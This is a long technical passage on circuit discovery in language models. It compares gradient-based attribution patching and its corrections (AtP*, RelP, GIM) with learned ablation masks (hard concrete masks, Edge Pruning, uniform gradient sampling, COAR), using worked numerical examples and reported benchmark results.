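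GradDrop needs L backward passes, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. The extra computation is often worthwhile for a single pair of prompts, but GradDrop helps less over a set, because cancellation depends on the particular prompt and tends to disappear in the average. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for single pairs, the attention correction alone for attention components over a set, and plain attribution patching for neurons over a set. AtP* did notably worse on indirect object identification when the exact test restored original activations to a corrupted run than when it put corrupted activations into the original run, and this remains unexplained.

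AtP* comes with a check for components that the shortlist still lacks:

1. Set aside the highest-scoring components, for example the top 1,024.
2. Ablate a random subset of the rest, including each component with a small probability p (0.01 or 0.03 in the experiments), and record the change in the output.
3. Repeat with many subsets. For each component, subtract the average change in the runs that left it intact from the average change in the runs that ablated it.
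4. Use a t-test on these differences to find an upper bound, so that one can say with, for instance, 99% confidence that no component outside the shortlist has a larger effect.

The bound tightens as the number of subsets grows, so we can learn something about millions of components from a few thousand runs, without exactly ablating each one.

The check assumes that effects roughly add up when several components are turned off together. Kramár and colleagues show that if pairs of components interact, the estimate for a component shifts by p times the sum of its interactions. When p is small, interactions barely change the estimate of a single component's effect, so the check is almost useless for finding components that matter only in combination.

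### When the metric itself has no slope

Plain attribution patching fails when the metric is KL divergence from the original output, because it gives every component a score of zero. Suppose a network gives two possible answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, and an ablation lowers the logit difference by 2. The probabilities become 55% and 45%, and the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.29. The slope of the divergence with respect to the logit difference is Q − P, where P and Q are the original and current probabilities of the first answer. In the intact network Q equals P, so the slope is zero, and by the chain rule so is every component's score.

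For a small change δ in the logit difference, the divergence is about ½ · P(1 − P) · δ². This approximation has no first-order term, and attribution patching drops the second-order term.

Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using a task-specific metric such as the logit difference, and *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports the same restriction. The resulting scores are usable, but they measure effects only on that metric. To measure effects on the whole output distribution, one can combine KL divergence with EAP-IG. *Beyond Patching* lists this combination as a separate method, EAP-IG-KL.

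The negative log probability has a milder form of the problem. Its slope with respect to the right answer's logit is P − 1, where P is the probability the network assigns to that answer, so the slope is only −0.01 when P is 0.99. This shrinks all the scores on that prompt by a similar factor, so their order changes little. Kramár and colleagues compared three metrics on indirect object identification and found little difference in how well AtP* ranked components.

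### Units that are switched off

Many networks contain units that output max(0, z), where z is the unit's total input. Suppose z is −3 on the original prompt and ablating a component raises it to 2. The unit's output then rises from 0 to 2, but the slope at −3 is zero, so the component's gradient score omits this effect.

GPT-2 uses a smooth version of this function called GELU, which can be even more misleading. Its slope at −3 is about −0.012, so attribution patching predicts a change of −0.06. The actual change is +1.96, so the estimate is far too small and has the wrong sign.

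When Kramár and colleagues scored neurons, they used the activation after the activation function, because the rest of the network responds more linearly to it. This keeps the function's nonlinearity from causing errors in the neuron's own score, but not in the scores of components that feed into the neuron. For edges into neurons, they propose the same kind of correction as for attention, which approximates the change in the neuron's input linearly, computes its new output exactly, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient from there. This adds little computation when each neuron is a separate component, but a lot when a whole MLP is treated as one.

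Another option is to evaluate gradients on the corrupted prompt, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does to estimate the effect of restoring original activations. In the GELU example, the unit is active on that prompt, with a slope of 1.09. This slope predicts that moving the input back from 2 to −3 will change the output by −5.4, but the true change is −1.96. The slope does at least show that the unit matters, although it estimates the effect of restoring activations rather than removing them.

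### Relevance patching

An alternative to averaging many slopes is to change the rules of the backward pass. Relevance patching (RelP), a method from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, multiplies the difference in activations by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. RelP uses the same forward pass and the same total computation as attribution patching, but its backward pass treats some quantities that depend on the activation as constants.

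The most important of these is probably the divisor in layer normalisation. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block and before the output. Ignoring some details, this divides a vector n by its length. Suppose n is (1, 0) and we replace it with (0, 1). The first coordinate of the rescaled vector falls from 1 to 0, but its gradient at (1, 0) is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change. If the backward pass holds the length fixed at 1, the estimate is −1, which is the true change.

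Kramár and colleagues analysed the same simplified case and found that holding the length fixed usually improves the estimate when the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, but often worsens it when they are close together. The method therefore suits replacing the whole residual stream better than replacing one head, which usually changes the stream only slightly.

A second rule halves the gradient through a product. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that multiplies an input of 3 by 4 to get a query and by 5 to get a key. The product of query and key is 12 · 15 = 180, and setting the input to zero removes all of it. The gradient predicts a fall of 360, because it counts the input once through the query and again through the key. Halving the gradient gives the right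 answer here, but Edin and colleagues point out that it is too crude when a component affects mainly one of the two factors.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact replacement in eight models, using 100 prompts for indirect object identification. The table shows the correlations of attribution patching and RelP, in that order, with the exact effects for four of the models.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
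|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already nearly perfect. The gains are large and require no extra compute, but they come from a single task. The correlations are also lowest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model and the closest in size to those people would most want to study this way.

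RelP also leaves some of the earlier failures unfixed. The experiments used no special rule for attention weights, so a saturated softmax remains a problem for queries and keys. RelP does not detect units that are switched off either. GELU multiplies z by a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP holds this factor constant. At z = −3 the factor is 0.001, so the predicted change in the earlier example becomes +0.007. This now has the right sign but is almost 300 times too small.

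### When exact ablation fails too

All these repairs aim to bring the gradient score closer to the effect of ablating one component. Sometimes that effect is itself a poor guide. Suppose two components can each produce an output alone:

y = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

With both components intact, y = 1. Removing either one leaves y at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. The slope with respect to m₁ is 1 − m₂, and the slope with respect to m₂ is 1 − m₁, so both are zero in the intact network. These gradient scores match the exact effects of ablating each component alone, which are also zero. Integrated gradients along one component's own path would also give zero, for any number of points.

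Compensation of this kind is common in language models. In the indirect object identification circuit, backup name movers took over when the original name movers were ablated. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. For every layer, they measured its direct effect on the predicted token's logit and the total effect of ablating it. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of an input they may need.

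In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20, which made up for part of what was lost. The model had trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training, so the redundancy was not simply a response to missing parts.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair appeared in several model families, especially in later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the network overcompensated, and ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

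Part of the compensation comes from the final layer normalisation rather than from a backup component. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that is left. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks by about 2%. The remaining 14.5 is scaled up to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30% of self-repair. They examined the tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation, so the amount of self-repair depends partly on the baseline.

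Edin and colleagues describe another source inside the attention mechanism. Let a head attend to three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and let their values be 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. Suppressing the first token's attention score shifts its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Only suppressing both changes it. The gradient with respect to the attention score of token j is

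sⱼ · Σ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

where s is an attention weight, g is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, and the sum runs over the other tokens. When all the tokens with substantial weight have the same g, the gradient nearly vanishes, even if g is large. In real models Edin and colleagues found this pattern on every input, between 65 and 1,200 times on average depending on the model and dataset, though the count depends on the thresholds they chose.

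Their method, GIM, estimates what would happen if several attention scores changed together. In the backward pass only, it recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the attention weights and keeps the gradient from vanishing. It also holds the divisor in layer normalisation constant and halves the gradients of products.

They tested GIM on a benchmark for finding circuits, using two measures. The first, CPR, averages the performance of circuits of different sizes relative to the full model. GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. Ranking edges by exact single ablations was feasible for three combinations of model and task. GIM scored slightly lower than this ranking on one (2.24 against 2.30) and much higher on the other two (2.02 against 1.21, and 2.47 against 0.85). This is good evidence that ranking edges by the exact effects of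 single ablations is not the best way to choose a circuit.

But a CPR above 1 means the circuits outperformed the full model on average. A method can score above 1 by leaving out components that the network uses but that work against the right answer. On the second measure, CMD, which penalises any departure from the full model's performance, GIM only matched EAP-IG.

The change to the softmax may also matter less than the argument for it suggests. Edin and colleagues removed GIM's three modifications one at a time and tested how well the method then scored input tokens. For Gemma-2-2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, one of their measures fell from 0.59 to 0.09 without the halving and to 0.37 with ordinary layer normalisation, but only to 0.53 with the ordinary softmax. The pattern was similar in many, but not all, of the other tests.

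Paths that change both components at once can also help. If m₁ and m₂ in the two-backup example move together from 0 to 1, the average slope is ½ for each, and the two scores add up to the full effect of removing both. A shared path like EAP-IG's is therefore useful here, although it gave the wrong answer for a single ablation when an output needed both components. Whether to estimate the joint or the individual effect depends on the causal question, as Edin and colleagues note.

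The random-subset check in AtP* does not solve this problem. The two backups have an interaction of −1 and no individual effects, so at p = 0.01 the check would assign each an effect of −0.01. Finding such a pair requires ablations that often remove both backups, as sampled masks can.

### When gradient scores can be trusted

Gradient scores work best for finding candidates among many small components. Kramár and colleagues recommend them for neurons and parts of heads, and suggest ordinary ablation for whole layers, which are usually few enough to test directly. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective at finding the largest effects when the two prompts were unrelated fragments of text, so the replacement activations need not come from a closely matched prompt. The errors described in the previous section are a reason not to rely on the sizes of the scores for factual recall,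 even when their order is useful.

Gradient scores need a metric with a nonzero slope where one takes the gradient, which rules out KL divergence in the intact network. Scores for queries and keys need the exact attention weights, and scores for components that feed into MLP neurons need a similar correction or some exact ablations. For large replacements in the residual stream, RelP is a better default than the ordinary gradient.

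If missing a few components would matter, the random-subset check can bound their individual effects. Ablating some low-scoring components exactly is also sensible, because none of the repairs covers every kind of flat slope. A low score that passes these tests is reasonable evidence that removing that component alone would change little, but not that all the low-scoring components can be removed together.

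## How is a random ablation mask learned?

Finding a set of components that a network can lose together requires ablating many of them at once. Learned masks turn this into a training problem. In most versions, the network's weights stay fixed and gradient descent adjusts how likely each component is to stay on. Mozer and Smolensky attached a coefficient to every unit in 1988 but kept it at 1, whereas learned masks change the coefficients during training.

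### The objective

Let m be a mask drawn from a distribution with one adjustable parameter for each component. For a given input, let P be the full network's output distribution and Qₘ the output distribution under the mask. Training looks for the parameters that minimise

E[ KL(P ‖ Qₘ) ] + λ · Σ Pr(mₖ ≠ 0)

The expectation E averages over inputs and random masks. The second term is called the L0 penalty, after the mathematical name for the number of nonzero entries in a list. The sum of the probabilities is the expected number of components that stay at least partly on, and λ is the penalty for each one. With λ = 0.001, dropping a component lowers the total if it raises the average divergence by less than 0.001. Li and Janson point out that the threshold in the greedy search ACDC expresses the same trade-off, although ACDC tends to need a larger value to reach a circuit of the same size.

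The first term could instead measure errors against the correct answers. Li and Janson prefer divergence from the full model because a model may be less accurate on one task in exchange for doing better on others. A mask trained on the correct answers can then outperform the full model by removing the parts that lower its accuracy, even though those parts affect the model's actual output. This can't happen with KL divergence, because the full model already scores zero, the lowest possible value.

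### Why the mask is random

The most direct approach would make every mask entry either 0 or 1, but gradient descent works by small changes, and such an entry has no small changes to make. One way around this is to learn a probability π that the entry is 1. If D(1) is the average damage with the component on and D(0) the damage with it off, the expected damage is

π · D(1) + (1 − π) · D(0)

This is smooth in π, and its slope is D(1) − D(0), the effect of switching the component on while the rest of the mask varies at random. We want this slope, but measuring it directly takes separate runs for every component. The computer samples the mask entry by drawing a random number u and setting the entry to 1 if u is less than π. Backpropagation cannot compute the slope through this step either, because a tiny change in π almost never changes the entry.

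Li and Janson considered an estimator of the slope that uses only the losses. It multiplies the loss by 1/π when the component is on and by −1/(1 − π) when it is off, then averages over runs. If π is 0.5 and the loss is around 4 because other components are off, each run contributes about +8 or −8. If the component's own effect is 0.01, the estimator would need about 640,000 runs to reduce the standard error to the size of that effect. Li and Janson found the estimates poor because most of their variance came from which other edges happened to be off.

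A second approach trains a fixed mask whose values can be fractions between 0 and 1. Suppose setting a component's mask to m causes damage of (1 − m)² and adds a penalty of 0.5 · m. The total is 1 at m = 0 and 0.5 at m = 1, but it is lowest at m = 0.75, where it is about 0.44. Training therefore settles on 0.75, which leaves unclear whether the component belongs in the circuit. KL divergence encourages fractional values like this because it is flat at the intact network, so lowering m slightly from 1 reduces the penalty and adds almost no damage.

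If a coin flip that keeps the component with probability π replaces the fraction, the expected total in this example is (1 − π) + 0.5 · π, or 1 − 0.5 · π. This falls as π rises, so the best choice is π = 1 and the component stays. With many components and independent coin flips, the expected total is linear in each probability when the others are held fixed, so at least one of the best solutions has every probability at 0 or 1. The difficulty is keeping this property while still having something to differentiate.

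### The hard concrete distribution

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, proposed a compromise that most later work on learned masks adopted. They wanted to remove weights from a network during training to make it smaller and faster, and explaining its outputs was not part of the aim. They considered two simpler options. The straight-through estimator ignores the coin flip's step when it computes the gradient, which biases the result. The concrete distribution, a smoothed coin flip, never gives exactly 0. Their hard concrete distribution modifies the latter. It produces a mask entry in four steps:

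1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid( (log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β ), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).
3. Stretch the result: s̄ = s · (ζ − γ) + γ.
4. Clip it: m = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

The learned parameter is log α. In the second step, log u − log(1 − u) turns the uniform draw into noise that can take any value and is symmetric around zero. Adding log α shifts this noise up or down, so a higher log α makes a high mask value more likely. The temperature β controls how strongly s is concentrated near 0 and 1. As β approaches 0, the distribution becomes a coin flip between 0 and 1, and the useful gradient disappears.

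After the second step s lies strictly between 0 and 1. Louizos and colleagues set γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, so the third step computes 1.2 · s − 0.1 and the range becomes −0.1 to 1.1. Clipping then collects everything below 0 at exactly 0 and everything above 1 at exactly 1. With their temperature of 2/3 and log α = 0, some sample draws come out as follows:

| u | s | s̄ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
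| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.889 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

All the randomness is in u, which does not depend on log α. Once u is fixed, m is an ordinary function of log α, so backpropagation can pass through it. This is called the reparameterisation trick. In the middle row, m rises at a rate of 0.45 per unit of log α, so the gradient of the loss with respect to log α is 0.45 times its gradient with respect to m. In the first and last rows, clipping makes this rate zero, so those draws provide no information about how the component affects the loss.

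The probability that an entry is not zero has a simple formula:

Pr(m ≠ 0) = sigmoid( log α − β · log(−γ/ζ) )

With the usual settings, −β · log(−γ/ζ) is (2/3) · log 11, or about 1.6. At log α = 0 the probability is sigmoid(1.6), which is 0.83. By symmetry the entry is exactly 0 with probability 0.17, exactly 1 with probability 0.17, and somewhere in between with probability 0.66. Moving log α changes the split:

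| log α | Exactly 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

At log α = 5, only about one draw in 32 produces a gradient from the damage term, so the entry has nearly settled and would take many runs to change.

Louizos and colleagues drew only one mask for each batch of training examples. This makes the gradients noisier than averaging over several masks would, but they found it did not hurt the network's overall performance.

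### Penalty, target and threshold

The L0 penalty is the sum of the probabilities from the formula above. It is smooth in log α, so it has a slope even on draws where clipping blocks the gradient from the damage. An entry of 0.1 counts the same as an entry of 1, so shrinking an entry doesn't lower the penalty unless the entry reaches 0. By contrast, turning every component down a little does lower a penalty on the size of the mask, like the 0.5 · m in the earlier example.

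One practical problem is that nobody knows in advance how large a circuit a given λ will produce. The simplest remedy is to train with several values and compare the results. For their method Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues instead set a target for the fraction of edges to remove. If r is the current fraction and t the target, they add

λ₁ · (t − r) + λ₂ · (t − r)²

to the loss. Gradient descent lowers the total by changing the mask, while gradient ascent raises it by changing λ₁ and λ₂. As long as r lags behind t, λ₁ keeps growing, and the pressure to remove edges grows with it until r catches up.

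In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small, the target t rose from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps, so the network lost its edges gradually. The runs usually ended slightly short of the target. They therefore recommend setting t above 1 to get a very small circuit, even though a network can't lose more than all of its edges.

They also found it hard to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone. They added a mask entry for each component and multiplied it into the entries of all the edges leaving that component, so that a single change could remove hundreds of edges. Li and Janson address the same issue with a penalty that is larger for an edge when the components at its ends have few other edges in the circuit.

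Training produces a probability distribution, but a circuit is a definite list of components. Louizos and colleagues removed the noise after training and set each mask value to min(1, max(0, 1.2 · sigmoid(log α) − 0.1)). This is enough for running the network, but the value is still a fraction whenever log α is between about −2.4 and 2.4, so finding a circuit also requires a threshold.

Bhaskar and colleagues choose the cutoff after training. They average all the mask values and search for a cutoff that keeps that proportion of entries. If five entries end at 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, so three of the five are kept and any cutoff between 0.3 and 0.6 works. Their cutoffs were usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

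The threshold's effect depends on how many entries are still undecided. When Li and Janson trained hard concrete masks on the edges of GPT-2 small, many parameters were still around zero after 10,000 batches. They kept edges with parameters above 0.5, and adding those with parameters between −1 and 0.5 generally made little difference to performance.

### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson think hard concrete masks work because sampling gradients at partial ablations gives a rough estimate of the effect of switching a component fully on. They doubt that the L0 penalty is the real reason. They designed uniform gradient sampling (UGS) to make that estimate more accurate.

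UGS keeps a number θ between 0 and 1 for each edge, as an estimate of the probability that the edge belongs in the circuit. It sets w = θ(1 − θ) and draws the mask entry as follows:

- With probability w, the entry is uniform between 0 and 1.
- With probability θ − w/2, it is exactly 1.
- With probability 1 − θ − w/2, it is exactly 0.

For θ = 0.8, w is 0.16, so the entry is uniform with probability 0.16, exactly 1 with probability 0.72 and exactly 0 with probability 0.12. Its average is 0.16 · 0.5 + 0.72 = 0.8, which equals θ, and the average equals θ for every other θ too. Drawing the entry takes only one random number u. When θ = 0.8, the entry is (0.8 − u)/0.16 + 0.5, clipped to between 0 and 1. It is uniform when u falls between 0.72 and 0.88.

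Only the uniform draws contribute gradients from the damage term. These gradients can estimate the effect of switching an edge on because the slopes along a path add up to the total change, which is the identity behind integrated gradients. UGS takes the slopes at random points instead of evenly spaced ones. For the earlier function y = 4m − m², a draw of m = 0.3 gives a slope of 3.4 and a draw of m = 0.9 gives 2.2, but the average over uniform draws is exactly 3, the full effect. A single draw is therefore a noisy but unbiased estimate. The rest of the mask is also random, so the average covers many combinations of other edges and gives the slope D(1) − D(0), which an ordinary coin flip could not provide.

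The hard concrete distribution weights the slopes unevenly. One can show from its formula that the expected gradient with respect to log α is

∫₀¹ (dL/dm) · F(m)(1 − F(m)) dm

where F(m) is the probability that the entry is at most m. At log α = 0 the weight F(1 − F) varies only between 0.14 and 0.25, so the result is close to a uniform average. At log α = 2, however, a slope near m = 1 gets about nine times the weight of a slope near m = 0. For components that training already tends to keep, the estimate leans towards the slope near m = 1, where attribution patching takes its gradient.

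UGS also relies on an approximation. The identity is exact when one edge is partly ablated and every other edge is fully on or off, but running the network separately for each edge would again take too long. UGS therefore partly ablates many edges in the same run and assumes that they barely affect one another's estimates. Li and Janson start every edge at θ = 0.73, which makes w about 0.2, so roughly 6,400 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small are partly ablated in each of the first runs. The assumption is probably weakest in these runs, because w shrinks as the values of θ approach 0 or 1, and fewer edges are then partly ablated.

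A larger w gives an edge more uniform draws, which makes the estimate for that edge less noisy but disturbs the estimates for other edges. Under simplifying assumptions, Li and Janson derive that the best w is roughly proportional to θ(1 − θ). A typical batch contains five inputs, each run under 12 different masks. About ten of these 60 runs provide a gradient for an edge with θ = 0.8, but more than half of all batches provide none for an edge with θ = 0.99.

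After drawing a mask, UGS also switches off every edge with an end that has lost every path from the network's input or every path to its output. At the end of training, all but a handful of the parameters are far from 0.5, so the choice of 0.5 as the final threshold matters little.

With random masks, the average gradient can be nonzero for the two backup components from the previous section, each of which can produce the output alone. Their output was y = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂), and its slope with respect to m₁ is 1 − m₂. In the intact network m₂ is 1, so the ordinary gradient is 0. If m₂ is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average slope is ½, which reflects that the first component matters whenever the second is weakened. Under the full UGS distribution, the average slope is 1 − θ₂, which is 0.2 when θ₂ = 0.8.

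One can also work out where training leads. Let the damage be 1 − y and the price of a component 0.1. The expected total is then

(1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) + 0.1 · (θ₁ + θ₂)

If both values start at 0.73, both rise at first, because losing both components would do a lot of damage. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.9, the two slopes are zero and the total is 0.19, but this balance is unstable. If θ₂ drops slightly below 0.9, the first component becomes more valuable and θ₁ rises. That makes the second component less valuable, so θ₂ falls further. Training ends with one component kept and the other removed, at a total of 0.1. Which one is kept depends on random noise.

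Learning a mask also makes it possible to train the constants for optimal ablation at the same time as the probabilities. The best constants depend on what else has been removed, so ACDC and edge attribution patching would need to find new ones for every candidate circuit, which is not feasible. Li and Janson update a constant only through edges that are fully off in that run. Otherwise, training would tune the constant to work well when blended with the original activation rather than as a replacement for it.

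### From attention heads to edges

Voita, Talbot and colleagues applied learned masks to attention heads in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), the same year that Michel and colleagues scored heads by the slope at the intact network. Voita's group multiplied the output of each head in a translation model by a hard concrete gate, so a removed head contributed zero. They drew new gates for every batch and varied λ to get models with different numbers of heads. In one test, they removed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence, and translation quality hardly dropped.

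Almost every gate ended up either open or closed, although the penalty only encourages gates to close. Voita and colleagues attribute this to the noise. A gate with log α near 0 multiplies its head's output by a different random number in every batch, so the later layers receive an unpredictable signal, while a gate with a very high or very low log α stays nearly constant. Once the gates have settled, one can keep a head if its gate is more likely to be exactly 1 than exactly 0, which for this distribution means log α is above 0.

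Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's weights while they pruned its heads. They froze the decoder, which produces the translation, so that it could not compensate for the removed heads, but the remaining encoder heads could still partly compensate. The result shows which heads are enough after some retraining, and these may differ from the heads the original network used.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, tested whether BERT already contained information such as the grammatical relations between words. The usual test trains a small classifier network on the model's activations, but the classifier may learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues instead froze BERT's weights and trained a hard concrete mask over them, along with a simpler output layer. They set λ to 0 for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next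 half and then held it constant. Their masks ranged from one entry for each of 72 weight matrices to one entry for each weight.

Training a mask can also teach the network a task, because choosing which weights to keep is a way of fitting data. As a control, Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of BERT with random weights above its word embeddings. The score fell from 87 to 54 for identifying grammatical relations but only from 93 to 88 for labelling parts of speech, perhaps because the embeddings alone often reveal a word's part of speech.

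Researchers still use subnetwork probing, as in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), and still learn gates on attention heads. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites recent work in which Nam and colleagues learn such gates to separate heads that help with a task from heads that interfere.

Conmy and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing to whole components to compare it with ACDC. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues, and independently Li and Janson, applied hard concrete masks to edges. Normally all components in a layer read the same residual stream, but with edge masks each one receives its own mixture of original and replaced activations. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore store the output of every earlier component separately and add up the right mixture at each input. This takes considerably more memory, and they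 needed 32 GPUs for the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama.

### Regression on random ablations

One can also sample random masks without learning where to sample them. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR:

1. Choose a random subset of components of a fixed size, such as 5% of the total, and ablate them.
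2. Record the model's output on one example.
3. Repeat many times with new subsets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were on.

The regression gives the approximation

output ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

in which each mask entry is 0 or 1 and the weight wₖ is the score of component k. No gradients of the network are necessary, so the method also works on models that have none, such as random forests.

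Each run yields one number, so the regression needs many runs. Shah and colleagues used 100,000 random subsets for an image classifier with 22,720 components and 200,000 for a larger one with 82,944. A masked run with a backward pass gives a slope for thousands of mask entries at once, but learning a mask does not necessarily take less compute in total. Li and Janson used 10,000 batches of 60, which is 600,000 masked runs. Those runs produce one circuit for a whole task, while COAR produces separate scores for every example.

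Shah and colleagues tested the scores on new random subsets of the same size. For the classifier with 22,720 components, the scores' predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for scores from ablating one component at a time. So even a purely additive model predicts better when it is fitted to joint ablations. For a smaller classifier, they fitted the regression to runs with 10% of the components ablated. The correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when the test subsets grew to 15% of the components.

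A circuit usually has to work with far more than 15% of the network off, which matters for components like the two backups. If each backup is off in 10% of runs, independently of the other, the regression gives each a weight of 0.1, because switching one on helps only when the other is off. The weights therefore predict that removing both will lower the output by 0.2, but it actually falls by 1. The random-subset check of Kramár and colleagues has this weakness to a greater degree, since it ablates even fewer components at a time. A learned mask can adjust as the circuit shrinks. Once one backup is off in most runs, the average slope for the other approaches 1, so training strongly favors keeping it.

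## Do learned masks find better circuits than gradient scores?

The first direct comparison did not show that learned masks find better circuits than gradient scores, although one would expect them to, because training ablates many components together. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues compared their greedy search, ACDC, with hard concrete masks over whole components and with the slope that Michel and colleagues had used to score heads, extended to other components. They measured how well each method recovered five known circuits. ACDC had the largest area under the curve on three, including indirect object identification and year ranges. They judged ACDC the best method overall, though it did badly in some settings and depended heavily on the metric and the corrupted prompts.

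### From component masks to edge masks

Conmy and colleagues counted correct and incorrect edges, which put component masks at a disadvantage. A component mask does not choose edges, so they counted every edge between two components that the mask kept. If the true circuit is a chain of ten components joined by nine edges, a mask that keeps exactly those ten components is counted as having 45 edges, one for each pair, and 36 of them are wrong.

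In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues avoided this with Edge Pruning, which masks the edges themselves. They also changed the main test from checking whether a circuit matched one found by hand to measuring how closely its output followed the full model's.

The choice of test affects the comparison as much as the choice of method. When Bhaskar and colleagues compared their circuits with hand-found ones, component by component, Edge Pruning and ACDC agreed with them about equally well. On indirect object identification, the area under the curve was 0.826 for Edge Pruning and 0.811 for ACDC. On year ranges, the figures were 0.925 and 0.960, respectively. The advantage of edge masks is that they reproduce the model's output with fewer edges.

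### Results on GPT-2 small and CodeLlama

Earlier studies had usually tested a circuit on the same prompts that produced it. Bhaskar and colleagues kept separate prompts for testing. Their four tasks on GPT-2 small were:

- indirect object identification with a single sentence template (50 training and 50 test prompts)
- the same task with 30 templates (200 and 36,084)
- year ranges (150 and 12,240)
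- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name (150 and 378)

On the single-template and pronoun tasks, Edge Pruning was about as faithful as ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) for larger circuits and slightly better for small ones. It was clearly better on the other two tasks. With 30 templates, it found a circuit with 1.2% of the edges that was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. ACDC's smallest circuits on this task had a KL divergence above 0.69, so they did worse than choosing between the two names at random. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that scoring edges separately works well enough only when the prompts or the possible answers hardly vary.

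These gains were consistent across runs. Over 12 random starts on the 30-template task, the divergence stayed between about 0.26 and 0.31. The circuits themselves varied more. On the tasks tested this way, two circuits usually shared 50–70% of the edges that appeared in either.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on two networks built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a small transformer. One program computes the fraction of x's seen so far, and the other reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. Conmy and colleagues had found that ACDC does the same when the baseline is zero, as it was here, so this result doesn't favor either method. Bhaskar and colleagues also had to adjust the training settings somewhat for the list-reversing network, because it was easy to prune too little or too much. With an ordinary language model, there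 is no known circuit to guide such adjustments.

The largest test used CodeLlama-13B. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". One circuit came from prompts with an instruction and another from prompts with three worked examples:

| Edges kept | Number of edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
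| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the edges, and its accuracy on its own type of prompt is within three percentage points of the full model's. But each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about one prompt in ten, so accuracy overstates how closely they match. The experiment shows that mask training is feasible at this size, but not that it works better than gradient scores there, because it included no other method for comparison.

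Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) gave similar gains on GPT-2 small. Li and Janson found a circuit for indirect object identification with 385 edges, again about 1.2% of the total, and a KL divergence of 0.220. It had 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with comparable divergence, and 48% lower divergence than the best ACDC circuit of comparable size. On this task and on year ranges, UGS gave the best trade-off between size and divergence under all four baselines they tried.

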